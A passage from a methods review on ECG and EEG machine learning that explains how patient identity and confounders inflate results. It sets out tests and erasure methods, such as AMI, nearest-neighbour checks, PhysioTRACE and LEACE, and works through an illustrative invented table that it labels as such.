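These percentages can't be compared directly with the F1 score, because a single false alarm misclassifies a whole recording. Conduction defects may explain many of the false alarms, since they can make an ordinary beat look like a ventricular one and were present in 52.5% of the false alarms in the larger collection. A patient-wise split can't reveal such mistakes if few of the test patients have conduction defects.

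### Why separating patients is necessary but not sufficient

High accuracy on the training data is almost meaningless when there are more dimensions than people. Take the 17 students in the stress dataset and represent each by an average embedding $z_p$ of 200 numbers, the size that LaBraM and CBraMod produce. A linear classifier needs weights *w* and a constant *b* that satisfy

$$w\cdot z_p+b=y_p,\qquad p=1,\dots,17$$

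where $y_p$ is 1 for a stressed student and −1 for the others. That is 17 equations with 201 unknowns. If the points are in general position, which here means that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through any of the others, a solution exists for every choice of labels. There are 131,072 ways to label 17 students, and a linear classifier can fit all of them perfectly. The same holds for the averages of all 70 recordings.

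With a record-wise split, a new recording from a familiar student will probably land near that student's other recordings, so the same solution gives the right answer. A patient-wise split is necessary because it tests the classifier on students who appear in none of the equations, so memorised labels don't help. In practice, researchers penalise large weights and train on many varying windows, so a classifier may not fit every labelling exactly, but success in training still isn't evidence of a marker for stress.

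Splitting by patient in the final step also doesn't guarantee that earlier steps excluded the test patients. *PACE-ECG* pretrained its encoder on the full archive, including every test patient, then used a patient-wise split to train and test classifiers that predict death after a heart attack. The pretraining used no outcomes, so the encoder could not have memorised who died, but it may still represent the test patients better than patients it has never seen. The paper discloses the overlap and also tests on two outside groups, which is the right remedy.

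Information can also leak through the choice of features. Karbalaie and colleagues selected the ten most useful of 624 features before splitting their data. The ranking used the labels of people who later appeared in the test data, so even the patient-wise accuracy of 66% may be too high, although they argue that the selection introduced no bias because the features stayed the same throughout.

Sometimes researchers can't verify that the training and test sets contain different patients. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) used the Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo collection, which has no patient identifiers, and had to treat every recording as coming from a different person. The disorder causes a distinctive slur at the start of the QRS complex that stays stable within a patient, so an undetected repeat patient could easily inflate the results. The researchers found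 no near-identical recordings among the positive cases, but they acknowledge that their check could miss two recordings of the same patient made years apart.

Even a perfect split between training and test patients leaves characteristics that the two sets share. In the Alzheimer's data used by Brookshire and colleagues, the patients were on average 73.9 years old and the comparison group 63.9. If ages were normally distributed with the published spreads, a classifier that used only age would have an AUC of about 0.77 on new people. EEG changes with age, so a network could use the age difference to separate the groups without detecting dementia. The two groups had the same numbers of men and women, so sex could not help.

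Device and site can have a similar effect if one clinic contributes most of the patients and another most of the healthy volunteers. Researchers can address a suspected cause by matching the groups, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did for age, or by testing on hospitals left out of training. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) presents a statistical test of whether a variable such as age confounds a model's predictions, provided that the variable was recorded. Applied to brain scans from 1,865 people, the test revealed previously unreported confounders and showed that common corrections can fail to remove them.

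Finally, more segments per person don't make up for having few people. If each person contributes *m* windows out of a total of *N*, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a classifier's successes on two windows from the same person, the windows are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Aggul had 15,014 windows from 121 children, or about 124 each. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 240 independent windows. With a correlation of 1, which would mean that the classifier gets all of a child's windows right or all of them wrong, they would be worth 121.

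Aggul's best network for ADHD had a balanced accuracy of 73.4% per child, with a 95% confidence interval from 65.6% to 80.4%. Treating the windows as independent would have given an interval extending less than one percentage point on either side. The uncertainty is much greater in the stress dataset, which has 17 students. Tossing a coin for each student would give the correct answer for at least 12 of the 17 (71%) about 7% of the time.

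## How to test whether an embedding or a cluster reflects the patient

A patient-wise split shows how well a trained classifier works on new people, but clustering has no training and test data to split. The seven tests below examine clusters and embeddings directly, and most need only a patient number for each recording. Several can't distinguish a disease from a body type common among the people who have it, so no single result is conclusive.

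The data in this table are invented. Each of the eight patients has two recordings from different days, cut into short segments. An encoder produced one embedding per segment, and a clustering algorithm divided the 100 embeddings into two clusters. Each value in the last two columns applies to all of that patient's segments.

| Patient | Diagnosis | Segments | Cluster | Nearest segment in another recording | Nearest other patient |
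|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | disease | 44 | 1 | A | B (disease) |
| B | disease | 2 | 1 | B | A (disease) |
| C | disease | 2 | 2 | C | E (healthy) |
| D | disease | 2 | 2 | D | C (disease) |
| E | healthy | 44 | 2 | E | C (disease) |
| F | healthy | 2 | 2 | F | E (healthy) |
| G | healthy | 2 | 1 | G | A (disease) |
| H | healthy | 2 | 1 | A | A (disease) |

### 1. Compare the clusters with patients and with diagnoses

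Purity is the simplest measure of how well clusters match known groups. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* defines it as

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\max_j\,|\omega_k\cap c_j|$$

where $\omega_k$ is a cluster, $c_j$ is a known group and *N* is the number of items. In each cluster, we count the members of its most common group, then add up the counts and divide by *N*. In the invented table, 46 of the 50 segments in cluster 1 come from people with the disease, and 46 of the 50 in cluster 2 come from healthy people. The diagnostic purity is therefore 92%, which looks like a discovery.

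If we count each patient once, each cluster contains two people with the disease and two without. Purity falls to 50%, the lowest possible value when two diagnoses are equally common. The 92% came almost entirely from A and E, who supply 88 of the 100 segments and happen to have different diagnoses.

Purity also rises with the number of clusters, and reaches 100% when every item has its own. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for much of this. Mutual information, *I*, measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its group. scikit-learn's *adjusted_mutual_info_score* gives the adjusted version as

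$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\tfrac12\,(H_{\text{clusters}}+H_{\text{groups}})-E[I]}$$

where *H* is the uncertainty about an item's cluster or group before we know the other, and *E*[*I*] is the average mutual information of random groupings. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend AMI when the known groups are unequal and some are small, which is usually true of patients.

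For the 100 segments, AMI is 0.59 with diagnosis and 0.72 with patient. A higher score for patient than for diagnosis is a warning sign. Counting each patient once lowers the AMI with diagnosis to −0.13, slightly worse than the average random grouping.

AMI can still mislead. The random groupings used to calculate *E*[*I*] shuffle segments individually, which treats 44 segments from one person as 44 independent cases. *FastAMI* (2023) also points out that AMI favours clusterings with more clusters when several are compared with the same known groups. A low AMI between cluster and patient doesn't rule out grouping by patient. Every patient in the table lies entirely within one cluster, yet the score is only 0.72 because each cluster holds four patients. With thousands of patients and two clusters, it would be close to zero even if no patient were split between clusters.

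*Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of ECG foundation models, uses a related score, the adjusted Rand index, to measure how clearly embeddings separate by diagnosis and by source dataset. The same calculation works with patient IDs if a dataset has repeat recordings from the same patients.

### 2. Count neighbours from the same patient

One test is to find each segment's nearest neighbour in a different recording and check whether it comes from the same patient. The search excludes the segment's own recording because adjacent segments share electrodes, posture and heart rate, and may overlap.

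In the invented table, the nearest segment comes from the same patient for seven of the eight patients, or 98% of segments. The baseline is the rate expected by chance, which depends on how many segments each patient has. A random segment from outside the current recording would come from the same patient 28% of the time for A but only 1% of the time for B. Averaged over patients, chance is about 8%, so 88% (seven of eight) is a clearly positive result.

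*From Token to Rhythm* (2025) reports how often an ECG's nearest match among frozen embeddings was the same patient's other ECG, using 608 pairs of real recordings from PTB-XL. The rate was 49.7% for MELP (the model the paper introduces), 49.2% for ECG-FM, and 16.1% for MERL, which learns by matching ECGs with their written reports. All three rates are far above chance, but models can differ greatly on the same recordings.

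A positive result means that repeat recordings of a person lie close together. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be a device or a long-standing disease that the recordings share. A few patients with many recordings can also account for most of the matches, as may have happened in Subramanian's walking data.

Dividing the number of neighbours that share a segment's diagnosis by the number that share its patient doesn't work as a test for patients with a trait label. Every neighbour from the same patient then has the same diagnosis too, so the ratio can never fall below 1, even if all of the segment's neighbours come from that patient. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) uses this kind of ratio for microscope images, with tissue type in place of diagnosis and hospital in place of patient.

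### 3. Diagnose from other patients' recordings

One test is to predict each segment's diagnosis from its nearest neighbour, first with all other segments available and then with those from the same patient excluded. If accuracy falls sharply, the nearest neighbours in the first run were mostly segments from the same patient, which carry the same diagnosis.

With all segments available, the method is right for 98% of the invented segments, all except H's. When it can't use other segments from the same patient, it is right only for A, B, D and F, who are half of the patients and have half of the segments. Shuffling the diagnoses between patients gives a baseline of 43%, because three of any patient's seven possible neighbours share that patient's diagnosis. With eight patients, 50% is no evidence that the embedding groups people by disease.

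This test can also make an embedding look worse than it is. Leaving out patient A removes 44 of the 50 segments with the disease. Only six of the remaining 56 segments have the right diagnosis, so a neighbour chosen at random would be right 11% of the time. Keeping the same number of segments from every patient reduces this problem. A subtype that only one patient in the collection has will fail the test whatever the embedding contains.

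Success shows that recordings from different patients group together, but this may be because people with the same diagnosis also share an age group or a clinic.

State labels allow a more direct comparison. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) work with small squares of tissue images from several medical centres. For each square, they measure the average distance to the nearest squares of the same tissue type from other centres, and to the nearest squares of a different tissue type from the same centre. The margin between the two distances runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the squares that share a tissue type are closer. For an ECG recorded during fibrillation, we would compare its distance to other patients' fibrillation with its distance to the same patient's normal rhythm. Recording 231 contains both normal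 and blocked beats from one woman, so it can be used for the same kind of comparison.

The method searches outwards until it finds enough images of each kind. An older version checked only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and on the largest dataset, 10–46% of images had a neighbour of either kind in that set. It skipped the rest without warning, so the researchers were comparing models on different images. ECG collections with thousands of beats per patient would have the same problem, because nearly all of a beat's nearest neighbours would share both its patient and its label.

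### 4. Re-cluster with one recording per patient

We can test this by clustering one randomly chosen recording per patient, and repeating the procedure perhaps a hundred times with a new draw each time. One person's repeat recordings can't form a cluster, because each run includes only one of them. If the same patients still group together whichever of their recordings we draw, the cluster reflects something lasting that several patients share.

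A feature that persists across a patient's recordings may still be body size or, if each patient has only one session, electrode placement. Researchers can also easily skip repeating the grouping on further recordings, even when they have the data. Gurnani and colleagues set aside enough ECGs to check whether patients would have stayed in the same atrial fibrillation group.

For state labels, a random draw will mostly pick normal beats and miss the rare ones. Drawing one beat of each type a patient has avoids this, but it includes some patients more than once, so we should then check whether different types of beat from the same patient cluster together.

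A method for choosing the number of clusters can also report clusters in data that has none. The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so an analyst who picks the number with the best score will always report at least two. Running the same procedure on artificial data with the same overall spread but no clusters shows how high a score to expect by chance.

### 5. Compare probes for patient and diagnosis

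Researchers can train two probes on the same frozen embeddings, one to identify the patient and one to predict the diagnosis. The probes need different data splits. The diagnosis probe should be tested on people who aren't in its training data, but the patient probe needs to train on earlier recordings of everyone in its test data. The time between recordings can also affect how well patients are identified. In one of Tai's experiments with the BIOT encoder, windows were matched to the right person 92% of the time, but 82% when there was a gap in time between the reference windows and the new ones.

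The two accuracies aren't directly comparable either, because one probe may have 36 people as its possible classes and the other only two diagnoses. Each accuracy needs to be compared with its own chance level. Comparing encoders on the same two tasks is more informative than comparing accuracy between the tasks.

Both probes often succeed. In the tissue study, Grisi and colleagues used nearest neighbours to predict tumour or normal tissue from the embeddings of 20 encoders, with balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99. They could predict the medical centre just as well, at 0.91 to 1.00. Tumour accuracy was 0.97 for both CONCH and Hibou-L, so the tumour probe couldn't reveal how their embeddings differed. The typical margin was 0.20 for CONCH and −0.44 for Hibou-L, meaning that a typical image lay closer to the same tissue from another centre in CONCH, but closer to different tissue from the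 same centre in Hibou-L.

When the centre probe predicted the centre more accurately from an encoder's embeddings, that encoder nearly always had a lower margin (rank correlation −0.94). The centre probe used nearest neighbours, so it depended on distances between embeddings, as the margin does. A linear patient probe can succeed using directions that hardly affect those distances, so it is a weaker guide to how recordings cluster.

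### 6. Resample whole patients

A confidence interval should reflect how much the result would change with different patients. To calculate one, draw patients at random with replacement, include all of each chosen patient's recordings, recalculate the score, and repeat at least a thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling recordings instead of people can make uncertainty intervals too narrow. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) scored how well probes could identify which of three EEG experiments a short recording came from, using 15,312 recordings from only four test participants. Intervals from resampling recordings were 14 to 31 times narrower than those from resampling people. They would have separated 27 of 28 pairs of models, whereas resampling people separated nine. For one model, the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.43 bits when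 they resampled recordings and from −0.33 to 0.93 bits when they resampled people. In an ECG dataset with 1,487 recordings from 1,324 patients, the choice of what to resample changed the widths by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5.

The *p*-value for diagnostic purity should be computed by shuffling diagnoses between patients, as when testing a classifier. In the invented table, there are 70 ways to assign the disease to four of the eight patients, and 68 of them give a diagnostic purity of at least 92%, so the *p*-value is 0.97. Shuffling the diagnoses of single segments would have given a *p*-value below one in a trillion.

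Resampling can't make up for having very few patients. With four people, the resulting interval is unreliable, so Mussabayeva and colleagues also report results with each person left out in turn. Drawing patients with replacement is also unsuitable when the clustering is rerun on each sample, because a patient drawn twice contributes identical points, which form artificial clusters. Drawing a subset without replacement, such as 80% of the patients, avoids this.

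### 7. Repeat with an untrained encoder

An encoder with random weights has learned nothing, but its output still depends on the signal. Running the earlier tests on its embeddings shows how much of the grouping by patient existed before training.

Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ECG researchers should always include this baseline. They fitted linear probes to the embeddings of five pretrained encoders and of an untrained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The table gives the AUCs of probes fitted with all the training labels, averaged over the labels in each set.

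| Labels | Untrained | CLOCS | HeartLang | MERL | KED | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five broad ECG classes (PTB-XL) | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| Rhythms (PTB-XL) | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.959 | 0.968 |
| Structural heart disease (EchoNext) | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.791 | 0.766 | 0.774 |
| Heart failure within a year | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

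The untrained encoder beat CLOCS, which learns from pairs of segments from the same patient, on three of the four sets. On structural heart disease, it did about as well as KED and D-BETA. It was much weaker on rhythms. With 1% of the rhythm labels, it scored 0.499, no better than guessing, while D-BETA scored 0.834.

Berger and colleagues tried 36 more untrained encoders, with different sampling rates, filters, scaling and designs, and found that the earlier result wasn't due to luck. On the five broad classes, the ResNets averaged 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The ViTs, a type of transformer, averaged 0.76 and varied more. The team suggests that the medically relevant signal in an ECG is so clear that random filters don't distort it.

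They did not test patient identity, but the same explanation could apply, since QRS height and width differ between people and would also pass through random filters. If an untrained encoder groups a patient's recordings as consistently as the trained one, training probably didn't create the grouping, though it would harm a search for subtypes just as much. If the trained encoder groups by patient much more strongly, its training is a likely cause. The comparison is fair only if both encoders have the same design and preprocessing, and it should use several sets of random weights for the untrained one.

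### Testing reliance with PhysioTRACE

These tests can show that patient identity affects the distances between embeddings or that a probe can predict it from them, but not that a diagnostic classifier uses it. For example, if a linear classifier's weight vector is orthogonal to the direction that identifies the patient, moving an embedding in that direction doesn't change the prediction.

PhysioTRACE tests whether a model uses a cue by changing how the cue is associated with the diagnosis. Mussabayeva and colleagues designed it for cues from the recording process, such as which device was used. Its four steps are Recover, Stress, Intervene and Verify.

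Recover measures how well a probe can read the cue from frozen embeddings. The result plays no part in the verdict.

Stress compares two linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings. The exposed classifier learns from data in which the cue goes with the diagnosis. The control classifier learns from the same data, weighted to make cue and diagnosis independent. Both are then fixed and tested on the same new recordings under two sets of weights, one that keeps the association from training ("aligned") and one that reverses it. A recording with diagnosis *y* and cue *u* gets a weight proportional to

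$$\frac{\pi(y,u)}{\hat p(y,u)}$$

where $\hat p$ is how often that combination occurs in the test data and $\pi$ is how often it should occur. With *A* for the weighted AUC, $f_e$ for the exposed classifier and $f_c$ for the control, the excess vulnerability is

$$G=\bigl[A_{\text{aligned}}(f_e)-A_{\text{reversed}}(f_e)\bigr]-\bigl[A_{\text{aligned}}(f_c)-A_{\text{reversed}}(f_c)\bigr]$$

Subtracting the control's loss removes the effect of anything that makes the reversed data harder for both classifiers. If *G* is too small, or its confidence interval includes zero, the result is "no reliance" and the procedure stops.

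The Intervene step uses the training data to find the directions that separate the values of the cue, removes them from the embeddings and recalculates *G* without retraining either classifier. The Verify step then certifies the removal if it reduces *G* by more than removing the same number of random directions does, and if it doesn't lower ordinary accuracy by more than a preset limit. Otherwise, the verdict is that there is reliance but the remedy is refused.

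Mussabayeva and colleagues first tried this on EEGs with a shortcut they built. EEG voltages are measured relative to a reference, such as one electrode or the average of all of them, and software can change the reference after the recording without changing the brain activity. The team made three versions of each recording with different references, then trained the exposed classifiers on data in which one reference appeared more often with abnormal EEGs.

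Reversing only that association lowered the exposed classifiers' AUC by 0.20 to 0.22, depending on how the encoder had been trained, and did not affect the control classifiers. For one encoder, the exposed classifier's AUC fell from 0.828 to 0.599, while the control's stayed at 0.768. The exposed classifier gave one normal recording a 76% probability of being abnormal with the average reference, but 14% and 19% with the other two references. The control gave all three versions of the recording between 32% and 36%.

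The control classifier shows most clearly that a classifier need not use a cue that its embeddings contain. A probe could identify the reference from the same embeddings 93% of the time, yet the control classifier lost no accuracy when the association changed. Removing two directions brought *G* almost to zero for every encoder and hardly changed ordinary accuracy. Because the researchers created the shortcut, the experiment shows that the procedure can detect one, but not how often classifiers rely on such shortcuts.

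### Three verdicts on ECG devices

The team then used PTB-XL, where the association between device and diagnosis occurs naturally. At one site, 82% of the ECGs from one device were normal, compared with 29% from another. These two devices supplied 8,888 ECGs from 7,237 patients. In a second pair of devices, at another site, which device was used had almost no association with diagnosis.

| | ECGFounder | ECGFounder, second device pair | CLEF-Small |
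|---|---|---|---|
| Excess vulnerability *G* | 0.023 | 0.00007 | 0.060 |
| *G* after removing one direction | 0.002 | not needed | 0.022 |
| Change in ordinary AUC (limit −0.01) | −0.004 | not needed | −0.039 |
| Verdict | reliance, remedy certified | no reliance | reliance, remedy refused |

For CLEF-Small, a single-lead encoder, the direction that separated the devices also helped with the diagnosis, so removing it hurt the diagnosis too much. A probe identified the device less accurately from CLEF-Small than from ECGFounder (AUC 0.90 and 0.96 within diagnosis groups), but the classifier built on CLEF-Small was more than twice as vulnerable. Probe accuracy would therefore have ranked the two encoders' vulnerability in the wrong order.

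These results reflect more than the device, because the two machines were also used in different years and on different patients. A classifier given just age, sex and recording year had a *G* of 0.061, higher than ECGFounder's. When the team used only the 3,147 ECGs with human-validated labels, ECGFounder's *G* fell to 0.002, below their own threshold of 0.01. Some groups in that subset were very small, but the result still makes the evidence that ECGFounder relies on the device rather weak.

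### When each value of the cue is one person

PhysioTRACE's weighting cannot reverse the association between patient and diagnosis when the diagnosis is a trait, such as dementia. The formula divides by zero unless the test data contain every combination of cue and diagnosis that the reversed data require. The two devices met this requirement because each had recorded both normal and abnormal ECGs, but a person diagnosed with dementia has no recordings labelled healthy.

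This method could work for state labels with three changes. First, the data should include only patients who have both labels, such as people whose atrial fibrillation comes and goes. Second, the same patients must appear in the training and test data, in recordings from different days, because the exposed classifier can't use the identity of someone it has never seen. Third, the researchers should create the association between patient and label themselves. In the exposed classifier's training data, a random half of the patients would contribute mostly fibrillation and the others mostly normal rhythm, while in the control's data every patient would contribute both equally. The researchers would then test both classifiers on recordings with the exposed classifier's training proportions, and again with those proportions reversed. Repeating the experiment with other random halves would show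 whether the result depends on which patients were chosen.

Removing identity may also mean removing many more directions from the embedding than removing a device does. One direction was enough to separate two devices, but separating 36 people can take up to 35 of the 200 directions in some EEG embeddings. The random comparison would have to remove the same number.

For trait labels, researchers can replace identity with a feature that sick and healthy people share, such as sex, heart rate or a range of QRS widths. *G* then measures reliance on that feature. This is arguably more useful than measuring reliance on identity when a classifier is meant for new patients, because it can't identify them but can still misclassify a wide QRS complex as a disease.

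### Two clusters of people with coronary disease

We can also apply the tests to a published claim of subtypes. Madrid and colleagues found two clusters, of 1,533 and 395 people, among 1,928 UK Biobank participants with coronary artery disease. They used only lead I and reduced each person's average embedding from 1,024 numbers to the 194 components that explain 90% of the variance. They then applied *k*-means and chose the number of clusters by silhouette score.

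Each person contributes only one point, so the analysis already meets the main requirement of the re-clustering test, and there are no same-patient neighbours to count. The *p*-values are also calculated with the person as the unit. Fisher's exact test compared 35 cases of atrial fibrillation in the smaller cluster with 66 in the larger one (*p* < 0.001), and 26 cases of heart failure with 54 (*p* = 0.01). From these counts, the risk in the smaller cluster was 2.1 times as high for atrial fibrillation (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.1) and 1.9 times as high for heart failure (1.2 to 2.9). These intervals don't include the uncertainty about which cluster each person belongs in.

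The clusters differ in average risk, but cluster membership is a very weak predictor of who will fall ill. Purity for atrial fibrillation is 94.8%, the same as it would be without any clusters, because most people in both clusters never developed it. The adjusted mutual information (AMI) between cluster and outcome is about 0.008.

It is still unknown whether the clusters are stable. The team could re-cluster random subsets of participants and see whether the same people stay together. They could also assign the three segments of each person's ten-second ECG to clusters separately, instead of averaging them. If many people had segments in different clusters, the grouping would not be reliable even within ten seconds. The silhouette method can't return a single cluster, so a result of two is not evidence that two distinct groups exist.

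Predicting each person's outcome from the outcomes of the nearest other people in the embedding would test whether the raised risk extends across the embedding or depends on where the *k*-means boundary falls. The result would be imprecise because there were only 101 cases of atrial fibrillation and 80 of heart failure.

Probes matter more here because the remaining alternative explanation is a shared bodily trait. The clusters were similar in the usual demographic measures and in diabetes, smoking and drinking. The team does not list heart rate among the characteristics, but the components most strongly linked to both outcomes correlated with shorter intervals between beats. If the smaller cluster mainly contains people with faster heart rates, a pulse measurement might identify the same risk. Comparing outcomes among people with similar heart rates would test this, as would clustering on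 heart rate and QRS width alone.

The comparison lacks an untrained encoder. If embeddings from one, put through the same steps, produced two clusters with a similar difference in risk, pretraining would have added little to this result. This is plausible because the team made its earlier clusters without an encoder, and those separated the risks better.

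## Methods for removing patient identity, and what they cost

If embeddings group by patient, researchers can try to remove the patient's contribution before clustering recordings or training a classifier. The simplest method is to subtract each patient's average embedding from all of that patient's embeddings. In the additive model of distances, this removes the patient offset completely, but it also removes part of the disease offset, and the amount removed varies between patients.

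### Subtracting each patient's average

Let $f_p$ be the share of patient *p*'s beats that are abnormal, and let $\delta$ be the shift from a normal beat to an abnormal one. If there are enough beats for the noise to average out, subtraction centres the two types on

$$\text{normal: } -f_p\,\delta\qquad\qquad \text{abnormal: } (1-f_p)\,\delta$$

When half of each patient's beats are abnormal, subtracting each patient's mean centres everyone's normal beats on −0.5$\delta$ and abnormal beats on 0.5$\delta$. In the earlier numerical example, the expected squared distance was 10 between two beats of the same type from different patients, and 3 between two beats of different types from one patient. Subtraction reduces the 10 to 2 and leaves the 3 unchanged, so a beat is then closest, on average, to others of its own type, whichever patient they come from.

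This stops working when patients have different mixes of beats, for example when 90% of patient A's beats are abnormal but only 10% of patient B's are.

| Beats | Position along the disease shift |
|---|---|
| A, normal | −0.9 |
| A, abnormal | 0.1 |
| B, normal | −0.1 |
| B, abnormal | 0.9 |

A's abnormal beats are now closer to B's normal beats (0.2) than to B's abnormal ones (0.8). This reversal happens whenever two patients' shares of abnormal beats differ by more than 50 percentage points, which is common in the MIT-BIH heartbeats. Recording 118 contains bundle branch block and no normal beats, so subtracting its average would put the blocked beats almost exactly where a healthy person's normal beats end up.

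If a patient has only one recording, subtracting the patient's mean embedding leaves zero. If a patient has two, the resulting embeddings are exact opposites, so the method separates the recordings even if nothing about the patient has changed.

Subtracting the average of only the normal beats avoids errors from patients' differing proportions of normal and abnormal beats, because abnormal beats are then at $\delta$ in every patient. Niroshana and colleagues did something similar when they rescaled heartbeat intervals using an hour of normal rhythm. But this method requires knowing which beats are normal, and some patients, like the woman in recording 207, have no normal beats.

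Subtracting each patient's average can even make people easier to identify. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns of this for erasure methods that, like this one, use the true label of each item. If A and B in the table above had the same patient offset, their beats would share two positions before subtraction, one for normal beats and one for abnormal. Afterward there would be four positions, each belonging to one person. A linear probe could not use this difference, because each person's beats average zero, but a nonlinear probe could identify the person from every beat.

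### Aligning EEG voltages

EEG researchers often apply a related correction to the voltages themselves, before any encoder sees them. Let $X_i$ be a segment of EEG with one row per electrode and *T* time points. Its covariance, $X_iX_i^\top/T$, describes how strong the signal is at each electrode and how the electrodes vary together. Euclidean alignment averages these matrices over a person's *n* segments and uses the result to rescale each one:

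$$\bar R=\frac1n\sum_i \frac{X_iX_i^\top}{T},\qquad \tilde X_i=\bar R^{-1/2}X_i$$

After Euclidean alignment, everyone's recordings have the same average covariance, with equal power at every electrode and no correlation between electrodes. Riemannian alignment does the same with a different kind of average. Both methods work without diagnoses but need several segments from each new person.

Alignment has the same weakness as mean subtraction. This is easy to see with a single electrode, where alignment just divides the signal by its typical size. Suppose a brain state doubles the signal's power from 1 to 2. Someone who is in that state 90% of the time has an average power of 1.9, so alignment gives their segments in that state a power of 1.05. Someone who is in it 10% of the time has an average of 1.1, so their segments in that state get a power of 1.82 and their other segments get 0.91.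 After alignment, the first person's segments in that state resemble the second person's segments outside it.

Alignment also doesn't remove some identifying features. Multiplying a signal by a constant changes the level of its 1/f background but not the slope. Aligning single-lead ECGs would amount to giving all recordings the same amplitude, and Thiebaud and colleagues could still recognise people from beats scaled this way. Lin and colleagues didn't align their EEGs, but suggest doing so might limit the rise in patient variance during fine-tuning.

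### Matching clusters between people

Clustering each person's recordings separately also removes the differences between people, as in Vazifeh and Fleischer's maps of single patients. Their algorithm finds clusters by treating the map as an image and detecting connected patches. It merges very small clusters into the nearest larger one, which could hide a rare type of beat.

After each patient's data is clustered separately, someone has to work out which clusters show the same condition in different patients. Positions on the patients' maps can't be compared, because the axes have no common meaning. Matching the largest clusters fails for people like the woman in recording 231, whose blocked beats outnumber her normal ones by four to one. Comparing average waveforms brings back the differences between patients that separate clustering was meant to avoid.

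A better option is to compare how each cluster differs from the same patient's normal beats. This works only if a condition changes everyone's recordings in a similar way, which Lin and colleagues measured for EEG embeddings. For each person *s*, they subtracted the average embedding in one state from the average in the other to get a shift $\Delta_s$. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of people:

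$$\bar c=\binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\Delta_i^\top\Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}$$

$\bar c$ is 1 if everyone's embedding moves in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. For the change from rest to mental arithmetic, it was between 0.07 and 0.15 depending on the model, and for sleep deprivation it was about 0. A summary table in the paper gives 0.16 for mental arithmetic, apparently because it uses medians.

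If each person's shift is the sum of a common shift and an unrelated personal one, $\bar c$ is roughly the fraction of the shift's squared length that comes from the common part. So only about 7 to 15% of the squared length of a typical arithmetic shift was shared, counting noise in the averages as personal. A classifier trained on many people can still find the shared direction, because the personal parts partly cancel. Matching clusters between two individuals would be unreliable, since their shifts are almost at right angles.

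### Linear erasure

Mean subtraction needs to know which patient each new recording comes from. Linear erasure learns one fixed transformation from labelled data and can then apply it to any embedding. Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the usual version, least-squares concept erasure, in *LEACE* (2023). It replaces an embedding *x* with

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the embeddings. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the overall average and rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the directions in which the patients' averages differ, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from *x* leaves all patients with the same average. The proof in *LEACE* establishes that equal averages are exactly what it takes to stop a linear classifier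 from doing better than one that ignores the embedding. Of all the linear transformations that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least.

LEACE flattens every recording along the directions in which patients' averages differ, so it also erases any changes within a patient along those directions. The number of directions grows with the number of people. With 201 people, the averages would normally differ in all 200 directions of an embedding from LaBraM or CBraMod, and erasure would leave nothing. Large ECG collections have more than enough people for this to happen. The study of coronary patients by Madrid and colleagues, for example, had 1,928 people and embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Researchers could instead remove only the directions in which patients differ most, but some identity would then remain readable.

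The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the transformation. A new patient's average embedding will generally differ from the others in directions that LEACE did not remove.

### What erasure did to EEG embeddings

Lin and colleagues applied LEACE to the frozen embeddings of their three EEG models. The table gives the accuracy of probes that identify the person (chance is 2.8%) and the change in a classifier's accuracy at recognising the state.

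| Dataset and model | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Nonlinear probe, after | State accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, LaBraM | 79.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% | +12.0 |
| Arithmetic, CBraMod | 70.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | +6.0 |
| Arithmetic, REVE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% | +7.4 |
| Sleep deprivation, LaBraM | 73.2% | 0.1% | 4.3% | +1.9 |
| Sleep deprivation, CBraMod | 73.2% | 0.4% | 5.5% | +0.9 |
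| Sleep deprivation, REVE | 97.3% | 1.1% | 56.4% | +7.4 |

The gains on arithmetic are the best direct evidence that identity can interfere with a classifier. They varied widely over three runs, and LaBraM's gain of 12.0 points had a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

An accuracy of zero is worse than guessing, and it may mean that the team fitted the transformation on all the windows. That would give every person's windows exactly the same average. If the probe's training windows then lie slightly to one side of that average, the person's remaining windows must lie to the other side, and the probe gets them wrong. Lin and colleagues do not state which people they used for fitting. But they removed one direction fewer than the number of people in the whole dataset, which also suggests that they included the people used to test the state classifier.

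That would not leak any labels, since LEACE used only the identities. It would still give the classifier a large advantage. Everyone in the arithmetic dataset contributed three minutes of rest and one minute of arithmetic, so everyone has the same mix of states, which is the ideal case for equalising averages. After erasure, each person's two recordings lie on opposite sides of a common centre, and the classifier only has to decide which is rest and which is arithmetic. This comparison is impossible for a new patient with only one recording.

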